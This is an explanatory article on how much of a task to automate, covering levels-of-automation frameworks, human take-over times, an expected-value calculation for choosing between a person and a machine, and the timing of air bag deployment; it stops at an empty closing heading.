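# How much to automate, from air bags and pacemakers to riding a bicycle

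## Levels of automation and human control

Automation means giving a machine work that a person would otherwise do. Few devices take over a whole task, so engineers speak of a level of automation, which is how much of the task a machine decides and carries out, from none to all of it. They also speak of human control, which is how far a person can determine what happens, whether by acting, choosing settings, approving or stopping. Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people work with machines, have argued for decades about whether more automation necessarily means less human control.

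An air bag inflates during a crash with no help from the driver, who could not react quickly enough to set it off. The main consideration is the time available between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when action still helps. A bicycle leaves steering, balance and effort to the rider, and for many riders that is the attraction. They value mastery, which means acquiring and exercising a skill for its own sake. Between these two is the phone camera, which focuses and sets the exposure by itself while its owner chooses the subject and the moment. Neither the time available nor the value of mastery determines how a camera should work.

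### Ten levels and four stages

In the 1970s people tended to call a system either automated or not. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* in response to that habit. The 1978 report dealt with the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors, but others soon applied the list far beyond that field. Later writers usually print a shortened version, which the table also uses.

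| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or leaving it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Waits a limited time, then acts | Vetoing before the time runs out |
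| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Notice afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Notice for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Perhaps notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it waits for a set time and then acts unless someone vetoes the action, so silence now allows the action instead of preventing it. If the operator has dozed off, a level 5 machine does nothing, which is a missed activation if the situation called for action. A level 6 machine acts, which is a false activation if it misread the situation. Both levels require enough time for a person to notice, decide and respond, which rules them out for an air bag. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts without consulting anyone, and the levels differ only in what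 the person is told, so the scale mixes control over the action with information about it.

Intermediate levels of automation attracted researchers because, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains, they were supposed to keep operators involved in the work. Involved operators were expected to know what the system was doing and cope better when they had to step in.

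A single number can also hide differences within one task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022) describes satellite navigation in a car in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*. The driver enters a destination and a departure time, the software works out possible routes from traffic conditions, and the driver picks one, perhaps because it is shorter or has better scenery. The system does almost all the gathering and analysis of traffic data. For the decision it is at about level 3, since it narrows the routes to a few, and for the action it is at level 1, because the driver still has to drive. An air bag system, by contrast, carries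 out all four stages itself.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the level of automation as the authority, which may vary over time, that a machine has over a given task or function. A driver who switches on cruise control raises the level only for controlling speed, and lowers it again by touching the brake.

### Shneiderman's two axes

The ten levels, even with four stages, still form a single scale from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) acknowledges that he used this scale in his own textbook. He now thinks it misled designers into believing that more automation must always reduce the user's control. He replaces it with a square, with computer automation increasing along the bottom and human control increasing up the side. A device can fall anywhere in the square.

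The lower right, with high automation and low human control, holds devices that must act rapidly: air bags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators (which deliver a shock to stop a dangerous heart rhythm) and defensive weapons. Shneiderman accepts that a person has no time to intervene in these cases, but he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and close monitoring of how the devices perform once many people use them. Automatic transmissions also belong in this quarter, but because changing gear on a normal road is predictable and well understood.

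Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking and playing with children are at the upper left, where human control is high and automation is low. People want to do these things themselves, to get better at them and to feel fully engaged. They may use a computer to train or to review how they did, but the goal, as Shneiderman puts it, "is in the doing". Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low in both automation and human control.

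Shneiderman puts cameras and elevators in the remaining quarter, the upper right. An elevator passenger presses one button to go up or down and another to choose a floor, and lights and a floor display confirm that the machine has registered the request. The machine keeps the doors shut between floors, coordinates several cars, and moves them according to the time of day. Firefighters and furniture movers can override it, stopping or replacing what it is doing. A phone camera shows a live preview while it adjusts aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct it. Shneiderman thinks this quarter is often, though not always, the right goal, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. He works through four designs for patient-controlled pain relief, one for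 each quarter of the square, to show that the same need can lead to any of them.

He also marks two danger zones, excessive automation and excessive human control. His main example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes, and the remedy is a guard that removes the dangerous option, such as an ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol, a train control system that prevents speeding on curves, or an oven door that will not open above 600°F during self-cleaning. Jet engines have a similar guard that allows reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

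A position on the square describes control at one moment, but people often exercise control at other moments. Shneiderman's 2022 essay discusses this as "time frames of control". Householders are glad to let a thermostat switch the heating on and off from minute to minute, but they want to choose the temperature for the evening or for a week away, and in summer they switch the system from heating to cooling. Shneiderman counts at least four time frames in an airliner: automatic systems govern the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers adjust speed, altitude and flight plans hour by hour, and the managers decide on maintenance week by week.

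The ten levels have no place for control through a setting made in advance, which governs what the machine does later. A thermostat that turns on a boiler at three in the morning without anyone's approval would rank near the top of the scale, although it is doing exactly what its owner wanted. Setting the heating in advance is a convenience, but for a device that must act in a fraction of a second, such a setting may be the only control a person can have.

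### What the axes measure

The camera scores high on both human control and automation only when its sub-tasks are counted together. In Shneiderman's account, the user controls composition, zoom and the moment of the shot, while software handles aperture, colour balance, focus and hand shake. He calls this shared control, meaning that person and machine each control part of the same task at the same time. But hardly any single sub-task is high on both axes. The user fully controls composition, for example, while aperture is fully automated on the usual setting. Within each sub-task, more automation still means less human control. If sub-tasks are added together this way, a car with air bags would also belong in the upper right, since the driver steers and the air bag deploys without human action.

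Bookkeeping explains only part of the effect. When the user touches the screen to move the focus, the machine still does all the focusing, but the person decides where it falls. The thermostat is a clearer example, since someone feeding a stove by hand does far more work than a thermostat's owner and has less control over the room's temperature. Shneiderman makes a similar point about surgical robots, which let surgeons cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach. Automation can take over a person's work while giving them more control over the result, but only if they have a chance to tell the machine what result to aim for, which again takes time.

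A land mine detects a footstep and explodes, and no one can approve or veto the explosion, so it is at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But Shneiderman rates it low on automation, so his horizontal axis must be measuring something like the sophistication of the machinery rather than the share of the task that the machine performs.

Other writers apply the axes just as loosely. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, rates the camera high on both axes but a word processor with a spell-checker low on both, even though a writer using a word processor chooses every word. Shneiderman himself lists spell checking among the functions that designers have set up to preserve the user's control. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review of software for schools and universities, is more careful. It notes that one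 system can offer several features, each with its own combination of control and automation for different tasks and users. On that view, each feature needs its own score, and a single dot for "the camera" is shorthand at best. Shneiderman concedes part of this when he says that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and automation for particular tasks.

Without such measures, the square is easy to read as a ranking. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls high automation with low human control "over-automation" and the opposite corner "over-control", and says that each has its own risks. Xu adds that context matters, including whether a situation calls for quick automatic action, but the labels still imply that the air bag is over-automated and the bicycle over-controlled. Shneiderman had put neither in a danger zone. Position on the square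 alone also can't separate a good device from a bad one in the lower right corner. Shneiderman objects to the Boeing software because it depended on one sensor and the pilots lacked training, and the square's axes measure neither of these.

A rule based on risk has the same problem, because high risk is a reason to require a human decision only when there is time for one. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes that an AI system decide alone in low-risk routine work, work under human supervision at moderate risk, and leave the final decision to a person when the risk is high. Liu and Xu have surgical robots and autonomous weapons in mind. Applied to an implanted defibrillator, the rule would defeat the purpose of the device, since the patient could die while waiting for a person to decide.

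Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, doubt that people want high control. They recall a debate in which the computer scientist Pattie Maes told Shneiderman that even with a perfect interface she would not repair her own car engine, because she wanted someone else to do it. They also think Shneiderman's framework leaves people supervising machines, a job that humans do badly, and that it limits automation while addressing only one psychological need, autonomy. The claim about a single need is too strong, since the framework's region for mastery is about competence, another need on their own list, though Shneiderman treats it briefly. The engine example is harder to answer, because some tasks are worth handing over entirely even when people have plenty of time to do them.

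### Do levels help designers?

The best-known levels today are for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published them, and the US road safety regulator adopted them. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver supervises and must take over at once when necessary. At Level 3 the driver can hand safety-critical functions to the car in certain traffic or surroundings. A Level 4 car performs all safety-critical functions, but only in certain areas and weather, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

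Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that these names describe only what the machine does. The driver has to do the rest, whether or not the remaining tasks make a job that a person can perform. They also note that nobody measures a car's level. Under the 2018 edition of the standard, a level reflects what the manufacturer intends a feature to do. Sheridan, whose work introduced levels of automation, has said that he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation".

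A special journal issue in 2018 examined whether they can serve as one. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on the existing levels had given conflicting results and, as EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports, he reviewed several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for an outcome. But he wanted to repair the levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes describing how people actually respond at each level and building more detailed frameworks from those descriptions. His worked example was a fuller version of the SAE scheme, in which Level 3 would give the driver more to do in navigating, watching the road and the system,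 and intervening. He also wanted to keep levels because they are handy and because designers should not discard the best tool that human factors research can offer them before there is another.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered that a tool that predicts poorly is not handy. Their argument rests largely on who took part in the experiments. The main evidence for levels was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, only four of which included any participants who were not students. To those four they added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. For each study, they examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance, which runs from −1 (each step up makes performance worse) to 1 (each step up makes it better). The correlation was 0 in three of the five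 studies, 1 in another and −0.816 in the remaining one. In the nuclear experiment, more automation went with better awareness of the situation, whereas the meta-analysis had found that awareness falls as automation rises. Five studies are few, and a rank correlation over a handful of levels is a crude measure, about which Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts. Still, these results give little support for using levels to forecast how a trained crew will perform.

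Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels but abandoned them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that can't be ranked as levels. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and no one said yes. Kaber had cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence of their worth. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the SAE scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking, so a car may brake by itself without that counting towards its level. This is a large omission when the question is how much a machine should do when time is short.

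They acknowledge the main limit of their case, which is that the pooled evidence does support predictions for simple work settings. Christopher Wickens, one of the three people behind the four stages, defends them more broadly. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that a model of trade-offs built on stages and levels can meet some of Kaber's concerns about usefulness in design. In a later reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens and colleagues (2020) argue that more automation improves performance as long as the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. If that is right, choosing a level requires an estimate of how often the machine will fail and how serious each failure will be. Sheridan, however, doubted in his contribution to the special issue that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. He thought the design of large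 systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

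## Calculating whether a person or a machine should act

Despite these doubts, Sheridan helped devise a calculation for the narrow job of noticing that something has gone wrong and responding to it. It compares how often a person and a machine would make mistakes, and how serious those mistakes would be. One mistake a person can make is responding too late.

### How quickly people respond

A person whose finger is already on a button takes about a quarter of a second to press it when a light comes on. That time covers seeing the light and moving the finger, but no decision. Braking takes longer because the foot has to reach the pedal. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled research on drivers whose cars had been driving themselves in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. In one of the fastest results, participants braked on average 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous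 red stop sign appeared. They knew they had to brake for the sign, so the figure includes moving the foot but little surprise, and no choice between braking and steering.

Most take-overs are slower. Zhang and colleagues measure take-over time from a request by the car, or from an event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to perceive the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, return hands and feet to the controls and begin to act. The measure excludes the time the car then needs to slow down or swerve. The 129 studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

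The longest average takeover time came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it, so it is a poor guide to how they would cope in an emergency. In the most urgent conditions, mostly with a crash no more than eight seconds away, the mean was 2.25 seconds. With no foreseeable crash, or at least 15 seconds to spare, it was 3.95 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while requests with a sound or vibration were answered 1.41 seconds faster than purely visual ones. Surprise also slowed drivers down. They took control a full second sooner the second time they were asked and, in a handful of studies, about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request.

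For safety, though, the average matters less than the slow end of the range. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions happen at the extremes. They add that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well, so a driver who takes the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. Of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that ten seconds was adequate.

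Drivers of Level 2 cars are supposed to keep watching the road, but they may not. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and results differed on whether it changed their mental workload.

A designer therefore needs to know the share of people who would respond too late. Suppose that half of all drivers respond within two seconds and nine in ten within four. If a hazard leaves four seconds to respond, a tenth of drivers will be too late, and if it leaves two seconds, half will be. If it leaves a tenth of a second, everyone will be too late. The designer can use the time available to estimate a rate of missed activations, which can go into a calculation.

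### The expected-value criterion

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, the average result over many occasions. Their method requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and how much is gained by right decisions and lost by wrong ones. It is much like signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise.

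A simple version of the calculation uses seven quantities. Let p be the probability that action is needed on a given occasion. Let m be the share of occasions needing action on which the human or machine fails to act, and f the share of occasions not needing action on which it is taken anyway. The subscripts h and a mark the rates for the human and the automatic machine, giving m_h, m_a, f_h and f_a. C_M is the cost of a missed activation and C_F the cost of a false one.

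On an average occasion, the person's mistakes cost p × m_h × C_M for misses plus (1 − p) × f_h × C_F for false activations. The machine's mistakes cost the same with m_a and f_a in place of m_h and f_h. The machine is better if its total is lower, which means that

p(m_h − m_a)C_M > (1 − p)(f_a − f_h)C_F

The left side is the harm the machine prevents by missing less often, and the right side is the harm it adds by acting more often when it shouldn't. A machine that makes fewer errors of both kinds is the better choice, however harmful each kind is. The calculation is useful when the machine misses less often but acts needlessly more often, as sensitive machines tend to do.

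Benefits don't appear separately here, although Sheridan and Parasuraman include them. The two costs already cover them if C_M is the whole difference between acting when action is needed and failing to act, and C_F is the whole difference between rightly doing nothing and acting needlessly. The benefit of braking in time is avoiding a crash, so adding it as a benefit when it is already in the cost of a miss would count it twice. Sheridan and Parasuraman also treat costs and benefits as independent of who does the job, which may not hold in practice. For example, a driver who brakes for a shadow may ease off after a moment, while a machine carries on to a full stop.

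Suppose that action is needed on one occasion in a hundred (p = 0.01) and that each miss does 1,000 units of harm. The person misses 30% of the occasions that need action and acts needlessly on 1% of the others. The machine misses 2% and acts needlessly on 5%. In 10,000 occasions, 100 need action. The person misses 30 of them and the machine 2, so the machine prevents 28 × 1,000 = 28,000 units of harm. On the other 9,900 occasions, the person acts needlessly 99 times and the machine 495 times, a difference of 396. The machine is therefore the better choice only if each needless action does less than 28,000 / 396, or about 71, units of harm.

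The table repeats the calculation with one thing changed at a time. All the figures are invented, and the counts are per 10,000 occasions.

| Case | Misses, person / machine | False activations, person / machine | Machine is better if a false activation costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 / 2 | 99 / 495 | 71 |
| No person can act in time | 100 / 2 | 0 / 495 | 198 |
| Need for action is ten times rarer | 3 / 0.2 | 100 / 500 | 7 |
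| Less sensitive machine | 30 / 10 | 99 / 198 | 202 |

If no person can act in time, m_h rises to 1. There is no point in giving anyone the job, so the alternative to the machine is to do nothing, and the person's false activations fall to zero. The limit rises from 71 to about 198, so lack of time favours the machine. But at 250 per false activation, which is above the limit, the machine still does more harm than good, even though nobody could take its place.

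The case for the machine is weaker when action is rarely needed. If the need is ten times rarer, there are a tenth as many misses to prevent but slightly more chances to act needlessly, and the limit drops to 7. Even in the original example, 495 of the machine's 593 activations are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same problem with warning systems, where keeping misses low when dangers are rare increases false alarms, and people may start to ignore the warnings. Someone who must approve each activation would have the same reason to stop taking the machine seriously.

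A designer can often trade one kind of error for the other by changing how strong a signal the machine needs before it acts. The last row shows a machine that misses 10% instead of 2% but acts needlessly on only 2% of occasions. If a false activation costs 100, the original machine does worse than the person, but the less sensitive one does better. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare modes of automation, and it makes sense to do that before rejecting the machine.

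So far the calculation has treated the task as if nobody minded who did it. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, a paper on collision avoidance, argue that a decision to automate must also take account of the operator's autonomy and preferences. One way to do so is to add a term V, the value the person places on doing the task on each occasion, in the same units as the costs. The machine is then better when

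p(m_h − m_a)C_M > (1 − p)(f_a − f_h)C_F + V

In the original example, if a false activation counts as a loss of 50 units, the machine does better than the person by 0.82 units per occasion. Anyone who values doing the task at more than that should keep it. This is small compared with the 1,000 units lost in a miss, but the person enjoys the task every time and misses something on only three occasions in a thousand. For a job like the car repair that Maes wanted someone else to do, V is negative, which strengthens the case for handing it over. If no person can act in time, V is zero because nobody gets to do the task.

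Both V and the step from time available to a miss rate extend Sheridan and Parasuraman's method. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) address timing more directly, using probability theory to analyse cases in which a machine takes authority from a person without being instructed to. They argue that whether "the human must have final authority over the automation", as designers often say, depends on the context.

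### People who only watch

The 30% miss rate in the example, m_h, is for a person who is doing the task. If a machine takes over and the person only watches, m_h is likely to rise, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*. Writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, Bainbridge noted that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that couldn't be automated, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

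Taking over from a machine requires skills and knowledge that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice, and has to take over when something is wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that practice.

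Even a well-practiced operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds has had no such preparation and must decide with very little information.

Watching an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the machine is used because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens.

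Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the system reaches its limit. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost its rightmost engine near California in 1985, at the end of a tiring flight. The aircraft began to roll right, and the autopilot countered by rolling left. The pilot had his or her hands off the controls while trying to diagnose the engine problem, and didn't notice the turned control wheel, which would have shown what the autopilot was doing. When the autopilot reached its limit, the right wing dropped and the aircraft dived. The pilot switched to manual control, recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely.

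Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to act. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, a machine should do it. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown can work. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. Comparing person with machine leaves out that option. For failures that develop at speeds in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent work on a realistic simulator. Perhaps the final irony, Bainbridge writes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

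Later experiments measured what happens when a machine stops doing the work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that more automation helps until the machine fails, and they compare this to trees: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on student participants.

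Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation. The average correlation with routine performance was 0.51, based on 16 experiments. For performance after the machine had broken down and people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34, based on nine. This negative correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, where the more automated version also chose the action instead of only analysing information, but that figure comes from only two experiments, both by members of the meta-analysis team.

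Evidence from professionals is limited and mixed. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots tracked, monitored and shot at targets in a flight simulator. In one version the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon, and in another the computer did all of the targeting. When the pilots kept control of the weapon, they responded faster on the monitoring task, which they always did by hand. But they tracked worst with no automation, so some help freed attention for the other tasks.

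Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no support for the tree analogy in their experiment with nuclear plant operators. Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment never failed. It helped operators carry out test procedures, and the fault was in a plant valve. A working tool might well help people deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the tool itself breaks. They also note that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, didn't measure routine performance, and tested whether operators knew which readings mattered but not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question is still open for complex workplaces, which seems right.

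Asking a person to approve the machine's decisions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which a computer aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it anyway. Most had not fully checked it against other available information, and people who had never seen the aid fail were the most likely to rely on it.

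Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 engineering students, comparing an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, and one that carried out the repairs after approval. Students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work, but uncritical reliance appeared with all three aids. Manzey and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found the reverse of the usual pattern. People whose machine would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when it broke down. Differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

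Multiplying the two miss rates in the example would therefore be wrong. The pair would miss only 30% of 2%, or 0.6%, if the person caught the machine's misses as reliably as when working alone, but many participants in these experiments did not keep checking independently of the machine.

The change in m_h can also bias the choice toward the machine. If the person in the original example misses 60% after months of watching, the limit on the cost of a false activation rises from 71 to about 146. The machine looks better although it hasn't improved. A fair comparison with manual work should use the miss rate of people who do the work regularly, and the calculation for a design that relies on supervisors should use the rate of people who mostly watch.

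*To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes a "cliff-edge" principle for complex, safety-critical work, under which designers should not automate a task until automation can take it over completely. This would avoid the half-automated jobs Bainbridge criticised. Applied strictly, it would also rule out the kind of help pilots had in the targeting experiment, where the computer found the targets and the pilots stayed involved.

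### Other people's costs, unknown odds and blame

An expected value adds everyone's costs together. In the original example, the 28 misses the machine prevents and the 396 extra false activations it causes may happen to different people. The sum is the same whether or not the people who suffer the false activations benefit from the machine. People may also disagree about the costs. A machine that recommends medical treatment needs a figure for how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with an untreated illness. With the numbers above, a patient who puts the cost of a false activation at 50 would want the machine, and a doctor who puts it at 100 would not.

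The probabilities may be unknown, especially for rare events. If p could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.01, the limit lies between 7 and 71, so the calculation doesn't show whether the person or the machine should act when a false activation costs 30. Human error rates are also hard to find. Jamieson and Skraaning recall a warning from 1985 that methods of dividing work between people and machines depend on large amounts of data about human performance, which "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One common alternative in decision theory, choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, doesn't need probabilities. But it doesn't help in the example, because the person and the machine both sometimes miss and so have the same worst outcome, a cost of 1,000 units.

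The inequality leaves out responsibility. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 failures, mostly involving people and automation, and concluded that almost every one came from poor design of the whole system rather than from a random fault in the machine or the person. Yet a supervisor may get the blame for failing to correct a machine in two seconds, even if hardly anyone could have. Bainbridge called this kind of job very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skill that the responsibility requires. When m_h is close to 1, nobody on the spot could have prevented the harm, and it makes more sense to look at the people who decided in advance when the machine should act.

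## Air bags

Years before any particular crash, engineers and regulators decide when an air bag should fire. The engineers program its crash sensor, and the regulators choose the crash tests a car must pass. A crash is over in about a tenth of a second, too fast for the driver to help make the decision.

### A crash in milliseconds

In the 1990s air bags were injuring and killing a growing number of people in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, asked NASA for help, and engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied the problem. *Advanced Air Bag Technology Assessment* (Phen, Dowdy and colleagues, 1998) gives a timeline for a car that hits a solid barrier at 48 km/h (30 mph), which had long been the main crash test in American regulations.

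| Time after the bumper touches | Car and air bag | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Car travelling at 48 km/h | Travelling at 48 km/h |
| 15–20 ms | Sensor has measured the deceleration and decides to fire | Has barely moved relative to the car |
| 25 ms | Bag forces its cover open; car has slowed to about 40 km/h | About 2 cm further forward |
| Just over 50 ms | Bag mostly full | About 12 cm further forward, about to meet the bag |
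| About 100 ms | Car at rest | At rest |

When the sensor is triggered, it sends a current to a small igniter, which in the inflators of the time lit pellets of sodium azide. The burning pellets gave off nitrogen, which passed through a filter, cooled and filled the bag. Meanwhile, the driver keeps moving at close to the original speed as the car slows down, and so seems to be thrown forward.

The bag should be nearly full and nearly still when the driver reaches it, because a bag that is still expanding hits the driver with great force. Any delay in filling the bag also leaves less distance in which to slow the driver down, which increases the forces on the body. Phen and colleagues therefore want the bag full before the driver has moved forward more than about 5 inches.

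A simplified crash shows how much time that leaves. Suppose a car slows from 48 km/h to a standstill in 100 milliseconds at a constant rate. Its original speed is 13.3 metres per second, so the deceleration *a* is 133 metres per second squared, nearly 14 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted occupant carries on at the original speed, and after a time *t* has moved forward relative to the car by a distance

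d = ½at²

Five inches is 0.127 metres, which gives

t = √(2 × 0.127 / 133) ≈ 0.044 seconds

A bag that takes 30 milliseconds to inflate must fire within about 14 milliseconds of contact. If an occupant sits so close that only 2 inches of movement are safe, the bag must fill within 28 milliseconds of contact, which it couldn't do even if it fired at the instant of contact.

The front end of a real car starts to crumple fairly gently. In Phen and colleagues' timeline, after 25 milliseconds the car is still doing about 40 km/h and the driver has moved about 2 cm. At constant deceleration, the car would have slowed to 36 km/h and the driver would have moved 4 cm. The gentle start allows up to 20 milliseconds for the sensor to detect the crash, but it also makes the signal weakest during that time.

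Newer systems are faster. *Deploys faster than a person can blink*, publicity from Bosch, a German company that makes air bag control units, gives ten milliseconds for interpreting the sensor data and 30 for filling the bag. The bag is full after 30 or 40 milliseconds, depending on whether the 30 includes the ten, compared with just over 50 in the 1998 timeline. The comparison is rough because Bosch doesn't tie its figures to a particular crash. According to Irwin's *Bosch Marks 40 Years of Airbag ECUs*, the control unit uses acceleration, rotation and pressure sensors and can fire up to nine air bags individually, depending on the type of crash.

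### Predicting how bad the crash will be

An air bag isn't worth firing in every collision. Phen and colleagues report that manufacturers typically set a bag to stay shut in crashes below 13 km/h and to fire in all crashes above 22 km/h. Between those speeds, it may or may not fire. Manufacturers check these limits with crash tests, and they also drive over rough roads and stage minor bumps to make sure the bag stays shut.

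In a severe crash, the system has to trigger the air bag before the car has lost most of its speed. Twenty milliseconds after hitting a barrier at 48 km/h, a car has slowed by less than 8 km/h. A car that hits the same barrier at 12 km/h and stops loses more speed than that, yet its air bag should stay shut. Because the speed lost so far doesn't distinguish a severe crash from a minor one, the software has to use how quickly the deceleration is increasing to predict how much more the car will slow down.

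How a car slows down in a crash depends on the car and on what it hits. Small and large cars slow down differently in the same test, and the difference between hitting a barrier and hitting a pole can be greater still. A pole may push some way into the front of a car before it meets anything stiff, so a dangerous crash can begin like a harmless one. Crashes that involve only one side of the front can be just as hard to recognise. Manufacturers test many such crashes but can't test them all, and even identical crashes produce somewhat different signals.

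An air bag can fail by firing too late, as well as through missed and false activations. Waiting for more data would improve the prediction, but it also delays the bag. If the sensor detects a pole crash only after 40 milliseconds, the bag will open towards a driver who has already moved into its path. The crash is severe enough to justify firing, but the driver may be hurt more than if the bag had stayed shut.

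Air bags with a low firing threshold protect more people in moderate crashes but also fire in minor ones, where the crash is unlikely to kill anyone and the bag might. By 1998 manufacturers were trying to shrink the grey area by raising the speed at which bags begin to fire. Some cars also used a higher threshold for people wearing seat belts. This fits the expected-value calculation, because a belt prevents much of the harm that a missed activation would cause.

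A sensor that detected an obstacle before contact would gain time, but Phen and colleagues saw limited potential in the idea. Nobody had established whether such a sensor could tell how heavy an obstacle was, and hitting a large cardboard box doesn't require an air bag. Irwin describes a later proposal from Bosch, in which a car that detects a coming crash would move its occupants into a safer sitting position before impact. If no crash follows, the occupants have lost only a little comfort, so the car can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to fire an air bag.

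### Deaths and lives saved

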